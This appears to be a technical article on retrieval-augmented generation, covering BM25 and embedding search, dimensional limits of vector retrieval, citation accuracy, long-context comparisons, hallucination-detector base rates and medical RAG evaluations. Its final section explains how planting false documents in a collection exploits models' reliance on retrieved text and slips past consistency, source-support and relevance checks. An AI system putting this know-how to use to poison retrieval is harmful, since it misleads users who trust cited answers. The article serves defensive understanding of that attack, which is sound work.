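| Splitting | 400 guidelines | 10,000 passages | Headings, dates, links between sections |
| Indexing | The passages | Word counts and vectors | Details that the vectors don't capture |
| Searching | The question | 100 candidate passages | Needed passages that rank too low |
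| Reranking | The question and the candidates | The best 10 passages | Passages that look irrelevant on their own |
| Building the prompt | Instructions, question, 10 passages | One input for the model | The order and origin of the passages |
| Answering | The prompt | An answer with citations | Evidence that the model overlooks or misreads |
| Checking | The answer and its sources | A verdict on each claim | False claims that pass, true ones that fail |

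### Splitting and indexing

Longer passages keep more of the surrounding text but cover more topics, which makes them harder to match to a specific question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.

If the software cuts section 6 just below its heading, the remaining passage is "Extend each interval by 24 hours", which doesn't mention kidneys, apixaban or surgery. Developers can reduce this loss of context by attaching the document's title and the section heading to every passage.

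Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested something similar at the prompt stage. The questions were about research papers, each identified only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Four of five models scored higher when the retrieved paragraphs came with their paper's title, abstract and section structure than with the paragraphs alone. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 0.47 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.04. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so each change amounts to between one and four questions.

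The software then builds an index, usually in two parts. One part records which words each passage contains. The other stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

### Searching by words and by meaning

The standard formula for word search is BM25, which grew out of work in London in the 1980s and 1990s. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, review the theory behind it. The score of passage D for question Q is the sum, over every word q in the question, of:

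IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

Here f is the number of times q occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length of all passages. The constant k, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score. The constant b, usually 0.75, controls how much the formula penalises long passages. IDF stands for inverse document frequency and gives rare words more weight:

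IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain q. If 20 of the hospital's 10,000 passages contain "apixaban" and 5,000 contain "patient", their weights are about 6.2 and 0.7. In a passage of average length with k = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, ten multiply it by 1.96, and the multiplier can never exceed 2.2. One mention of "apixaban" therefore counts for over four times as much as ten mentions of "patient".

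Word search should find section 3 easily. Section 6 scores zero, even with its heading attached, because the nurse wrote "poor kidney function" and the guideline uses "renal impairment".

Search by meaning can close that gap. The software computes a vector for the question and compares it with the stored vectors, typically by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ) / (|q| × |d|)

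Here q and d are the vectors of the question and the passage, m is how many numbers each contains, and |q| and |d| are the square roots of the sums of their squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

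Vector search is less reliable for exact names. A passage about rivaroxaban, a related drug with different instructions, may lie very close to one about apixaban. Lewis and colleagues found that BM25 beat their trained vector search on a fact-checking task, probably because the claims centred on named people and things. Their vector search did better on the other tasks.

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. A common way to merge them is to give each passage 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list and add the points. This can still hurt a passage that only one method finds. If section 6 comes third by meaning and doesn't appear on the word list, it gets 1/63, or 0.016. A passage that comes 50th on both lists gets 2/110, or 0.018, and ranks above it.

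### What a single vector cannot represent

The number of dimensions in a vector (how many numbers it contains) limits which groups of documents a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a version of this limit. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible group of k documents there must be some question vector that scores those k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, then:

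number of groups of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares volumes. The question vectors for two different groups must be at least 2γ apart, or their scores would be too similar to produce both rankings. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so at most that many small balls fit inside it.

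With a million documents and γ = 0.1, a system needs at least 52 dimensions to be able to return every possible group of 10 documents, and at least 3,296 for every group of 1,000. Large web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. But few users need every possible group of 1,000 documents, so the bound alone is weak evidence of a practical problem.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with exactly two right answers. The leading single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version with 46 profiles, replacing the liked items with synonyms lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and that of one embedding model, Qwen3, by 39%.

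The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues fit every pair from the 46 relevant profiles into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, and the models they tested have at least 1,024 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. If each question has ten relevant documents, going from a million documents to a billion would take about 60% more dimensions.

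The harder problem seems to be turning a question into the right vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each question. Those vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every dataset. The vectors that models produced rarely retrieved more than half, even after training on similar questions. The researchers used the known relevant documents to choose the best vectors, so the 95% figure shows that good vectors exist, but a model that sees only the question may have no practical way to find them.

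Multi-vector search stores a vector for every token of a passage. To score the passage, it finds each question token's highest similarity with any passage token, then adds these up. In the experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model trained on some LIMIT questions found 99.8% of the right profiles for new questions, compared with 6.8% for a much larger single-vector model. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some ranking tasks single vectors must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings can stay small. Multi-vector search takes more storage, since a passage of 256 tokens may need 256 vectors instead of one.

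### From candidates to a cited answer

A reranker is a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the match. It can connect "kidney" with "renal" in context, but it must run again for each passage, so most systems use it only on the candidates from the first search. In a small collection, it can score every passage. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) reports that a reranker consistently beat embeddings on a collection of fewer than 100 passages. A reranker can't recover a passage that the search missed, and it may discard section 6 if it scores each passage alone.

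The software then writes the prompt, which contains the instructions, the numbered passages and the question. The order of the passages can matter. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) tested a simple system that puts the retrieved passages back in their original document order. It matched or beat two more elaborate systems given the same number of tokens. In the hospital's case, that order would put the rule before its exception, as in the guideline.

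A model's citations may be incomplete even if its answer is right. Banerjee and colleagues planted two related facts in long texts, asked questions that drew on both, and told models to cite the lines they used. GPT-5 cited each fact at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o cited one 71% of the time and the other 21%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar gap. If a model answers "72 hours" but cites only section 3, the nurse who checks that section will find "48 hours" instead.

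Asking for citations may also improve the answers. In tests on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, a prompt that asked for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points. One open-weight model didn't benefit, and on an easier test there was almost no room for improvement. The prompt also included an instruction to answer entirely from the text and a way to decline, so the citations may not account for all of the gain.

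### The original formulation of 2020

Current systems usually put all the passages into one prompt. Lewis and colleagues instead had their generator, a model called BART with 400 million weights, read the question with one passage at a time. They then combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ sum over the top K passages z of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question and y is an answer. The search model assigns passage z the probability p(z | x), and the generator produces y with probability p(y | x, z) given that passage. K, the number of passages retrieved for each question, was 5 or 10 in training. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together on question-answer pairs, without labels identifying the right passage.

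Suppose search gives section 3 a probability of 0.6 and section 6 a probability of 0.4. The generator writes "48 hours" with probability 0.9 after reading section 3 and 0.1 after reading section 6, so the total for "48 hours" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The answer "72 hours" gets almost no probability, even though search found both sections, because the generator reads them separately and neither suggests 72 hours on its own.

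A second version, RAG-Token, computed the sum separately for each token, so the first half of an answer could come from one passage and the second half from another, but it still processed each passage separately. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), Fusion-in-Decoder changed this in 2021 by giving the generator all the passages together.

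### Why it should help, and how losses multiply

Retrieval lets a system answer from current text without retraining. Lewis and colleagues showed this with 82 political offices whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018. Using Wikipedia from the matching year, their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Likewise, a hospital can replace a withdrawn guideline in its index the same day.

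The model also reads much less text. If the hospital's 10,000 passages average 300 tokens, the collection has 3 million tokens, more than most context windows hold. Ten passages have only 3,000 tokens, which leaves far less irrelevant text to draw the model's attention away from the evidence. The nurse also gets a source she can open, which she wouldn't get if the model answered from memory.

None of this guarantees a correct answer. The collection may lack the evidence or contain an outdated guideline, and the model may ignore the retrieved passages. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage, and it can be one, but it also means that a correct answer doesn't prove the model used its sources.

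The success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose the search finds all the needed evidence for 80% of questions, the model uses that evidence in 90% of those cases, and it reads the evidence correctly 95% of the time when it does. The system then answers 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68% of questions correctly from the evidence. Perfect reading would raise this only to 72%, while a search that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to 77%.

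A measure of retrieval has to check whether the search found all the needed evidence. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues on questions that each drew on two to four news articles, the top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. A developer who checked only whether the search found something relevant would badly overrate it. GPT-5 still answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly from ten passages. Most of these questions required comparing articles or ordering events, so guessing probably helped.

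### Rewriting the question and searching again

Before searching, a model can rewrite the question in the collection's vocabulary, for instance by adding "renal impairment" to the nurse's question. In Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, combining this rewriting with filtering out irrelevant passages improved Llama 3.1 8B's results on the two hardest of five medical question sets by 12% and 8.2%. GPT-4o's results improved by 3.4% and 6.6%. These figures don't separate the effects of rewriting and filtering.

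In agentic retrieval, the model searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. After finding the 48-hour rule, it could search for "apixaban renal impairment" if nothing so far covers kidney function. This suits questions that depend on several passages, because the first result often contains the words needed for the second search. However, it takes longer and costs more, and an early mistake can misdirect later searches. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason over the full text beat both single and repeated search on a benchmark of long documents, though the model's developers ran the comparison.

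### Reading whole documents instead

The alternative to retrieval is to put whole documents into the context window. Early comparisons disagreed. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that long context did better, contrary to a 2023 study, and suggested that stronger models and longer inputs might explain the difference. In *LongBench v2* (2024), two models did better with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than with the full 128,000-token window, but GPT-4o did slightly better without retrieval.

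Later work suggests that whether long context or retrieval works better depends on the task. The LaRA benchmark (2025) tested 11 models on novels, papers and reports. According to the summary in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), long context did better on reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was more dependable when the model should decline to answer.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on the research-paper questions by giving the models either 11 whole papers or three paragraphs retrieved from those papers. The table shows scores on the 38 answerable questions, using the better of two retrieval formats for each model.

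| Model | Whole papers | Retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

All five models did better with whole papers, and so did three open-weight models on a larger set of 200 questions. Three paragraphs is not much text, though, and the comparison did not include hybrid search or rewriting, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

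With retrieval, the models declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the whole papers. The full test also included 12 unanswerable questions, where declining was correct. The extra refusals on those questions made the overall scores almost equal, so a buyer who saw only the totals would have missed the difference.

The gap is wider in the same study's test on news articles, where GPT-5 scored 86% using long context and 60% using retrieval. That comparison is much less fair, though, because the long input had already been narrowed to 20 articles plus every one that was needed, whereas the retrieval system always had to search all 609.

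Retrieval still requires less computation than long context. A model that reads a million tokens for every question processes more than 300 times as much text as one that reads ten passages of 300 tokens. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends long context when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents and retrieval when it is sparse. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a combined approach that starts with retrieval and reads the full text only when a question needs it.

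The hospital could use search to find the right guideline and then give the model the whole document. Twenty pages are roughly 13,000 tokens, which current models handle well, and section 6 would be in the prompt even if it didn't resemble the question. This works only if the search picks the right guideline, but finding one document on apixaban is much easier than finding both relevant passages.

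### Checking the answer claim by claim

A checker splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false, then compares each claim with the source. Suppose the model writes, "She should stop apixaban 72 hours before the operation, because poor kidney function slows its removal from the body." The first claim is correct, but only the two sections together support it, so a checker that reads one passage at a time will flag it as unsupported. The second claim is true, but it is unfaithful if it appears nowhere in the guideline.

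Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. If the checker shortens the first claim to "Patients should stop apixaban 72 hours before surgery", the claim loses its condition about kidney function, and section 3 seems to contradict it.

A cited passage can also support only part of a claim. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony. In its example, the summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited lines mention $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as accurate but insufficient. The prototype shows the cited lines and leaves any changes to the user. Its developers have not yet tested whether it helps lawyers find more errors.

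Long sources make checking harder. The transcripts in that prototype average about 3,760 lines, and a checker that reads a whole transcript at once can miss evidence for the same reasons as the model that wrote the summary.

Cutting the source into pieces also gives a checker more chances to accept an unsupported claim. Suppose it accepts a claim if any piece seems to support it, and wrongly finds support in 1% of unrelated pieces. It would then accept 1% of unsupported claims when checking one piece, but 63% when checking 100, if its errors are independent. The checker therefore has to weigh the results from all the pieces together. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this and report that it was more accurate than similar-sized models and detectors based on large language models, and much faster.

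Even a perfect checker of this kind would approve a claim that faithfully repeats a withdrawn guideline.

### Why most alarms can be false

A hallucination detector's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it doesn't flag. Even if both are 90%, the share of flagged claims that are actually false can be higher or lower than 90%, depending on how common false claims are.

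Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims and 5% of them are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are right. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and r the share of claims that are false, the share of alarms that are right is sr / (sr + (1 − c)(1 − r)). Raising the specificity to 99% would raise this share to 83%. Raising the sensitivity to 99% instead would raise it only to 34%, because the false alarms come from the true claims, which are far more numerous.

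As the language model improves, false claims become rarer, so a larger share of the detector's alarms are wrong. If only 1% of claims are false, about 8% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Longer answers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the detector's errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims has a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

A detector like this can still save a reviewer a lot of work, since she would find 45 of the 50 errors by reading 140 flagged claims instead of all 1,000. It would work poorly for deleting claims automatically, because it would remove about two true statements for every false one, possibly including the extra 24 hours in a guideline answer.

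The detector's error rates are also uncertain, because measuring them requires someone to decide which claims are false. When pairs of medical experts judged the same 972 statements for Kim and colleagues, their agreement on whether the statements were correct was only 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed far more, at 0.93, on which retrieved passage a citation referred to. A hospital can therefore measure fairly reliably whether its system's citations lead to the right passages, but it needs several reviewers per claim to measure how well a detector spots false medical statements.

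## When retrieval returns the wrong, incomplete or false text

Retrieval doesn't always improve a language model's answers. The search may return passages on the wrong subject, only part of a rule, or a document with false information. In a medical evaluation from November 2025, two models gave slightly worse answers with retrieved passages than without them.

### A medical evaluation, stage by stage

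Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts make 80,502 judgments about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with both models run with and without retrieval. Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half were in the style of American medical licensing exams. For each question, a biomedical search program picked 16 passages from research abstracts, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and teaching articles.

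The experts worked from lists of statements that a good answer to each question must include, 1,925 statements in all. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements required for its question.

| | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Required statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |
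| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |

Under this strict standard, a passage on the right disease counts as irrelevant if it supports none of the required statements. But some passages were plainly irrelevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer. Exam questions probably did worse because their long medical histories give the search many unhelpful details to match.

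When the models chose which retrieved passages to cite, 41% of GPT-4o's choices and 43% of Llama's were relevant. Random picks would have been relevant about 22% of the time, so the models had some ability to tell useful passages from useless ones. But GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 28%. Llama also cited sources that the search had not returned, which made up 38% of its citations. The researchers could not verify 77% of those, so about 29% of all Llama's citations were unverifiable, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

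The table shows how retrieval changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 (from 68.0%) | −1.0 (from 39.5%) |
| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every required statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

These drops in factuality are small, ranging from a net loss of two answers out of 200 (one point) to 12 (six points). The evaluation is therefore good evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

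GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one, presumably because it had learned most of these facts in training. These figures are therefore not strong evidence for better search. Llama depended more on the passages, with 93.8% of its statements correct when they were relevant and 85.5% when they were irrelevant. Even that gap may partly be due to differences in topic, because searches find good passages more easily on common topics, where models are also more accurate without them.

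Irrelevant passages also seem to have led the models to omit statements they would otherwise have included. Where the search found no support for a required statement, Llama included the statement 51.3% of the time without retrieval and 44.8% with it. Where a model cited a supporting passage, retrieval raised the inclusion rate from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama and from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain comes from how these cases were selected, since a model that cites a passage for a statement has usually made the statement.

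Both models date from 2024, and the experts judged the results of only one search program. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were correct. Kim and colleagues point out that each expert judged all the answers to a given question, so comparisons between versions are more reliable than the absolute rates. Their argument is reasonable, but a difference of one or two points is small compared with the disagreement between experts.

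### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. First, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama on the experts' relevance labels to filter out irrelevant passages. About 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it kept about 66% of the relevant ones. Second, they had the model answer each question without retrieved text, then used that answer as the search query. On one question set, this raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

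The table shows Llama's accuracy with 32 retrieved passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filter | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

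The largest gain Kim and colleagues report, 12 points on MedMCQA, is relative to no retrieval. Plain retrieval accounted for 9.2 of those points, and the repairs added the other 2.8. The repairs mattered most on MedQA, where they turned a loss of 3.6 points into a gain of 6.8. With 16 passages, the gain on MedQA was 9.0 points. The reported gains use the best of six passage counts, chosen after the fact, which slightly inflates them.

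GPT-4o gained less, and only on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. It already scored between 86% and 93% on the other three sets. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the search program with BM25 and with a newer embedding model, but neither was consistently better than the original on the same five sets.

### Where later studies found gains

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about retrieval in medicine. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four text collections. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered the average accuracy of the three smaller models by 1.9 to 7.1 points with every collection. For the two larger models, the change ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 0.5.

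On questions with written answers, the average gain was at most 1.2 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap, which is a poor guide to correctness. The choice of collection also made little difference. Posts from Yahoo Answers worked about as well as medical textbooks, which suggests that the models weren't relying heavily on the retrieved text.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also chose 100 research questions for which a judging model found that every search method had returned enough information, then added 20 unrelated documents to the prompt. The table shows accuracy with BM25 search.

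| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | With 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score about 33%. The test had only 100 questions, and only the gains for the two Llama models are clear. The searches normally returned five documents, so the unrelated documents greatly outnumbered the rest, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the added documents a small amount of distraction. Kim and colleagues found a similar proportion of useless text in ordinary search results, but those passages resembled the question. All five models in this test are about as old as the ones Kim and colleagues used, so the results don't show how newer models would perform.

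Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a stronger model, GPT-5, alongside four open-weight ones. Their system for skin diseases searches up to three times. After each search, a separate model checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, rewrites the query. They used existing exam questions and new questions based on case reports published after the models' training. The table shows the gains from retrieval in percentage points.

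| Model | Exam questions | New case reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 22.7 |

Retrieval helped most when the model was least able to answer from memory. GPT-5 already scored 92.7% on the exam questions without retrieval, so it had little room to improve. For the new cases, the system searched only reports from 2004 to 2024, so it could not look up the published diagnosis.

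However, the comparison covers only the questions where the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient, about 45% of each set. If the system answered the rest from memory, GPT-5's gain over all the new cases would be only about 1.5 points. Leaving out those questions probably explains much of the difference between the studies, because the models that Kim and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested had to work with whatever the search returned.

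### Relevant text that doesn't answer the question

A passage can be on the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging whether retrieved text is sufficient instead of whether it is relevant, and defines text as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself is insufficient.

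*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example about the "404" error on web pages. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that the error is supposedly named after. A paragraph explaining that the error means a missing page is highly relevant but insufficient to answer the question.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. The table shows what four models did with them.

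| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

With 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient texts, one answer changes a model's score by nearly two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But three of the four models gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions with insufficient texts.

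Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models decline to answer less often. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The Gemini figure comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Most of that fall is what a user would want, because 77% of the FreshQA texts were sufficient, so a model that declined only when its text was insufficient would have declined about 23% of the time.

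The number of wrong answers is therefore a better measure of the harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. However, the two figures probably cover different questions. The first appears to include all of them and the second only those for which the search failed, which may be harder. Retrieval also didn't increase errors in every model. On a set of questions that each require several facts, Mistral 7B declined to answer less often with retrieval (11.8% compared with 29.8%), but its share of wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%.

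Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident. A passage also supplies names and numbers of the right kind, which the model can copy into an answer. If Harrow's manager asks about a discount for early payment and the search returns a clause on late-payment interest, the prompt contains a percentage that the model could give as the discount.

One safeguard is to check whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question before answering. When judging this, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels for 93% of the 115 pairs. Declining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on larger test sets. Some were yes-or-no questions that could be guessed, and in others the text supplied a fact the model was missing. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency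 label and the model's own confidence to decide when to decline. For the same number of questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% in the cases where it helped. It made no difference for Gemma on the hardest set.

A system can also search again when the retrieved text is incomplete. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a model compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and starts a new search. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches for "rashes".

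They report that it answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it also had to choose among four collections, and that accuracy was up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. Google sells this product. A language model graded the answers, and the results don't separate wrong answers from refusals.

A sufficiency check cannot detect an exception that the retrieved text doesn't mention. If Harrow's manager asks only how to leave early, the 90 days' notice in clause 14 looks like a complete answer, so the check would not flag that Schedule 4 is missing.

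### Fifteen rounds of added text

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tried to measure how errors build up as flawed text accumulates. They tested six open-weight models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Round 0 had no added text, and each of the next 15 rounds added another snippet. One series used snippets that were mostly accurate and relevant but contained a few subtle errors, and the other used misleading or off-topic snippets.

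Reported hallucination rates rose from 78–90% in round 1 to 90–92% in round 15 with the relevant snippets, and from 88–96% to 100% with the other snippets. Wei and colleagues conclude that errors increase steadily until the model's attention "locks" after several rounds, after which corrections have little effect.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. The published table has no rate for round 0, when the models had no snippets. The scoring also counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any name or number missing from the reference answers, so it would mislabel many correct answers that included an extra detail.

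The measurements may also contain a more basic error. From round 7 onwards, all six models have the same average similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places. Six different models are unlikely to produce that result, so the software may have scored the shared snippets along with the answers. The main measure of "locking" levels off near 0.69, its maximum (the natural logarithm of 2). Comparing a short prompt with a much longer one may push it that high whatever the snippets contain.

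### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Retrieved text can also conflict with what the model learned in training. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o without retrieval judged a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that didn't fit the case. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models without retrieval described how long a person stays ill. With passages about past epidemics in the prompt, they gave the length of the flu season instead.

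In other cases, the model should answer from the retrieved text rather than from what it learned in training. A 2025 article by Rashtchian and Juan gives the example of a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023, but a model trained mostly on older text may answer eight.

A simple calculation shows when to prefer each. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability m, the retrieved text is right with probability r, and the two are independent. If they disagree, the relative chances are:

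text right : memory right = r(1 − m) : m(1 − r)

When the retrieved text and the model's memory disagree, the text is more likely to be right whenever its reliability, r, is greater than the memory's, m. If the model is 90% reliable on a textbook fact and the passage is 80% reliable, the odds favoring the text over memory are 0.08 to 0.18, so memory is more than twice as likely to be right. For a rule that changed last month, m might be 0.3 and r 0.95. The odds are then 0.665 to 0.015, so the text is about 44 times as likely to be right.

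r must include the chance that the passage applies to the question. The prolactin limit of 25, for example, may have been accurate in its original setting. For private facts, such as Harrow's notice period, the model's memory is almost useless and it should nearly always follow the text. If the manager asks what the contract says, the answer should follow the contract even when the contract is wrong about the law, though a helpful answer would point out the conflict.

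Models seem to rely more on retrieved text than on what they learned in training, which is what their developers usually want. The 2020 system by Lewis and colleagues rarely named the right political leaders when it was given Wikipedia from the wrong year, and about 90% of GPT-4o's citations in the medical evaluation were to retrieved passages. This reliance can lower accuracy on questions that a model already answers well. GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA fell from 92.2% to about 90–91% when it was given one to eight passages. This net change doesn't show how many correct answers became wrong with the passages, or how many wrong ones became correct.

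### False documents planted in a collection

Anyone who can add documents to a collection could exploit this tendency by planting a false one, even without access to the model. Keyword and vector search both rank passages by how well they match the question, not by whether they are true. A false passage on the right subject can rank as high as a true one, and the model receives both in the same form. The planted passage can also produce the same false answer for everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a fact the model invents often varies from one run to the next.

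This consistency defeats several common checks. Comparing repeated answers will reveal little disagreement, and comparing the answer with its source will show that the source supports it. Kim and colleagues' filter checks for relevance, and a planted document is likely to be relevant. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient text explicitly allows the text to contain a wrong answer, because the right answer isn't available when the check runs.

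Contradiction is a more useful warning sign, because the system can decline to answer if the search returns both the false document and a true one. In Hintsanen's small test, an instruction in the prompt handled contradictory sources better than the automatic gate did. But there is no contradiction to detect if the false document is the only one the search returns on its subject.

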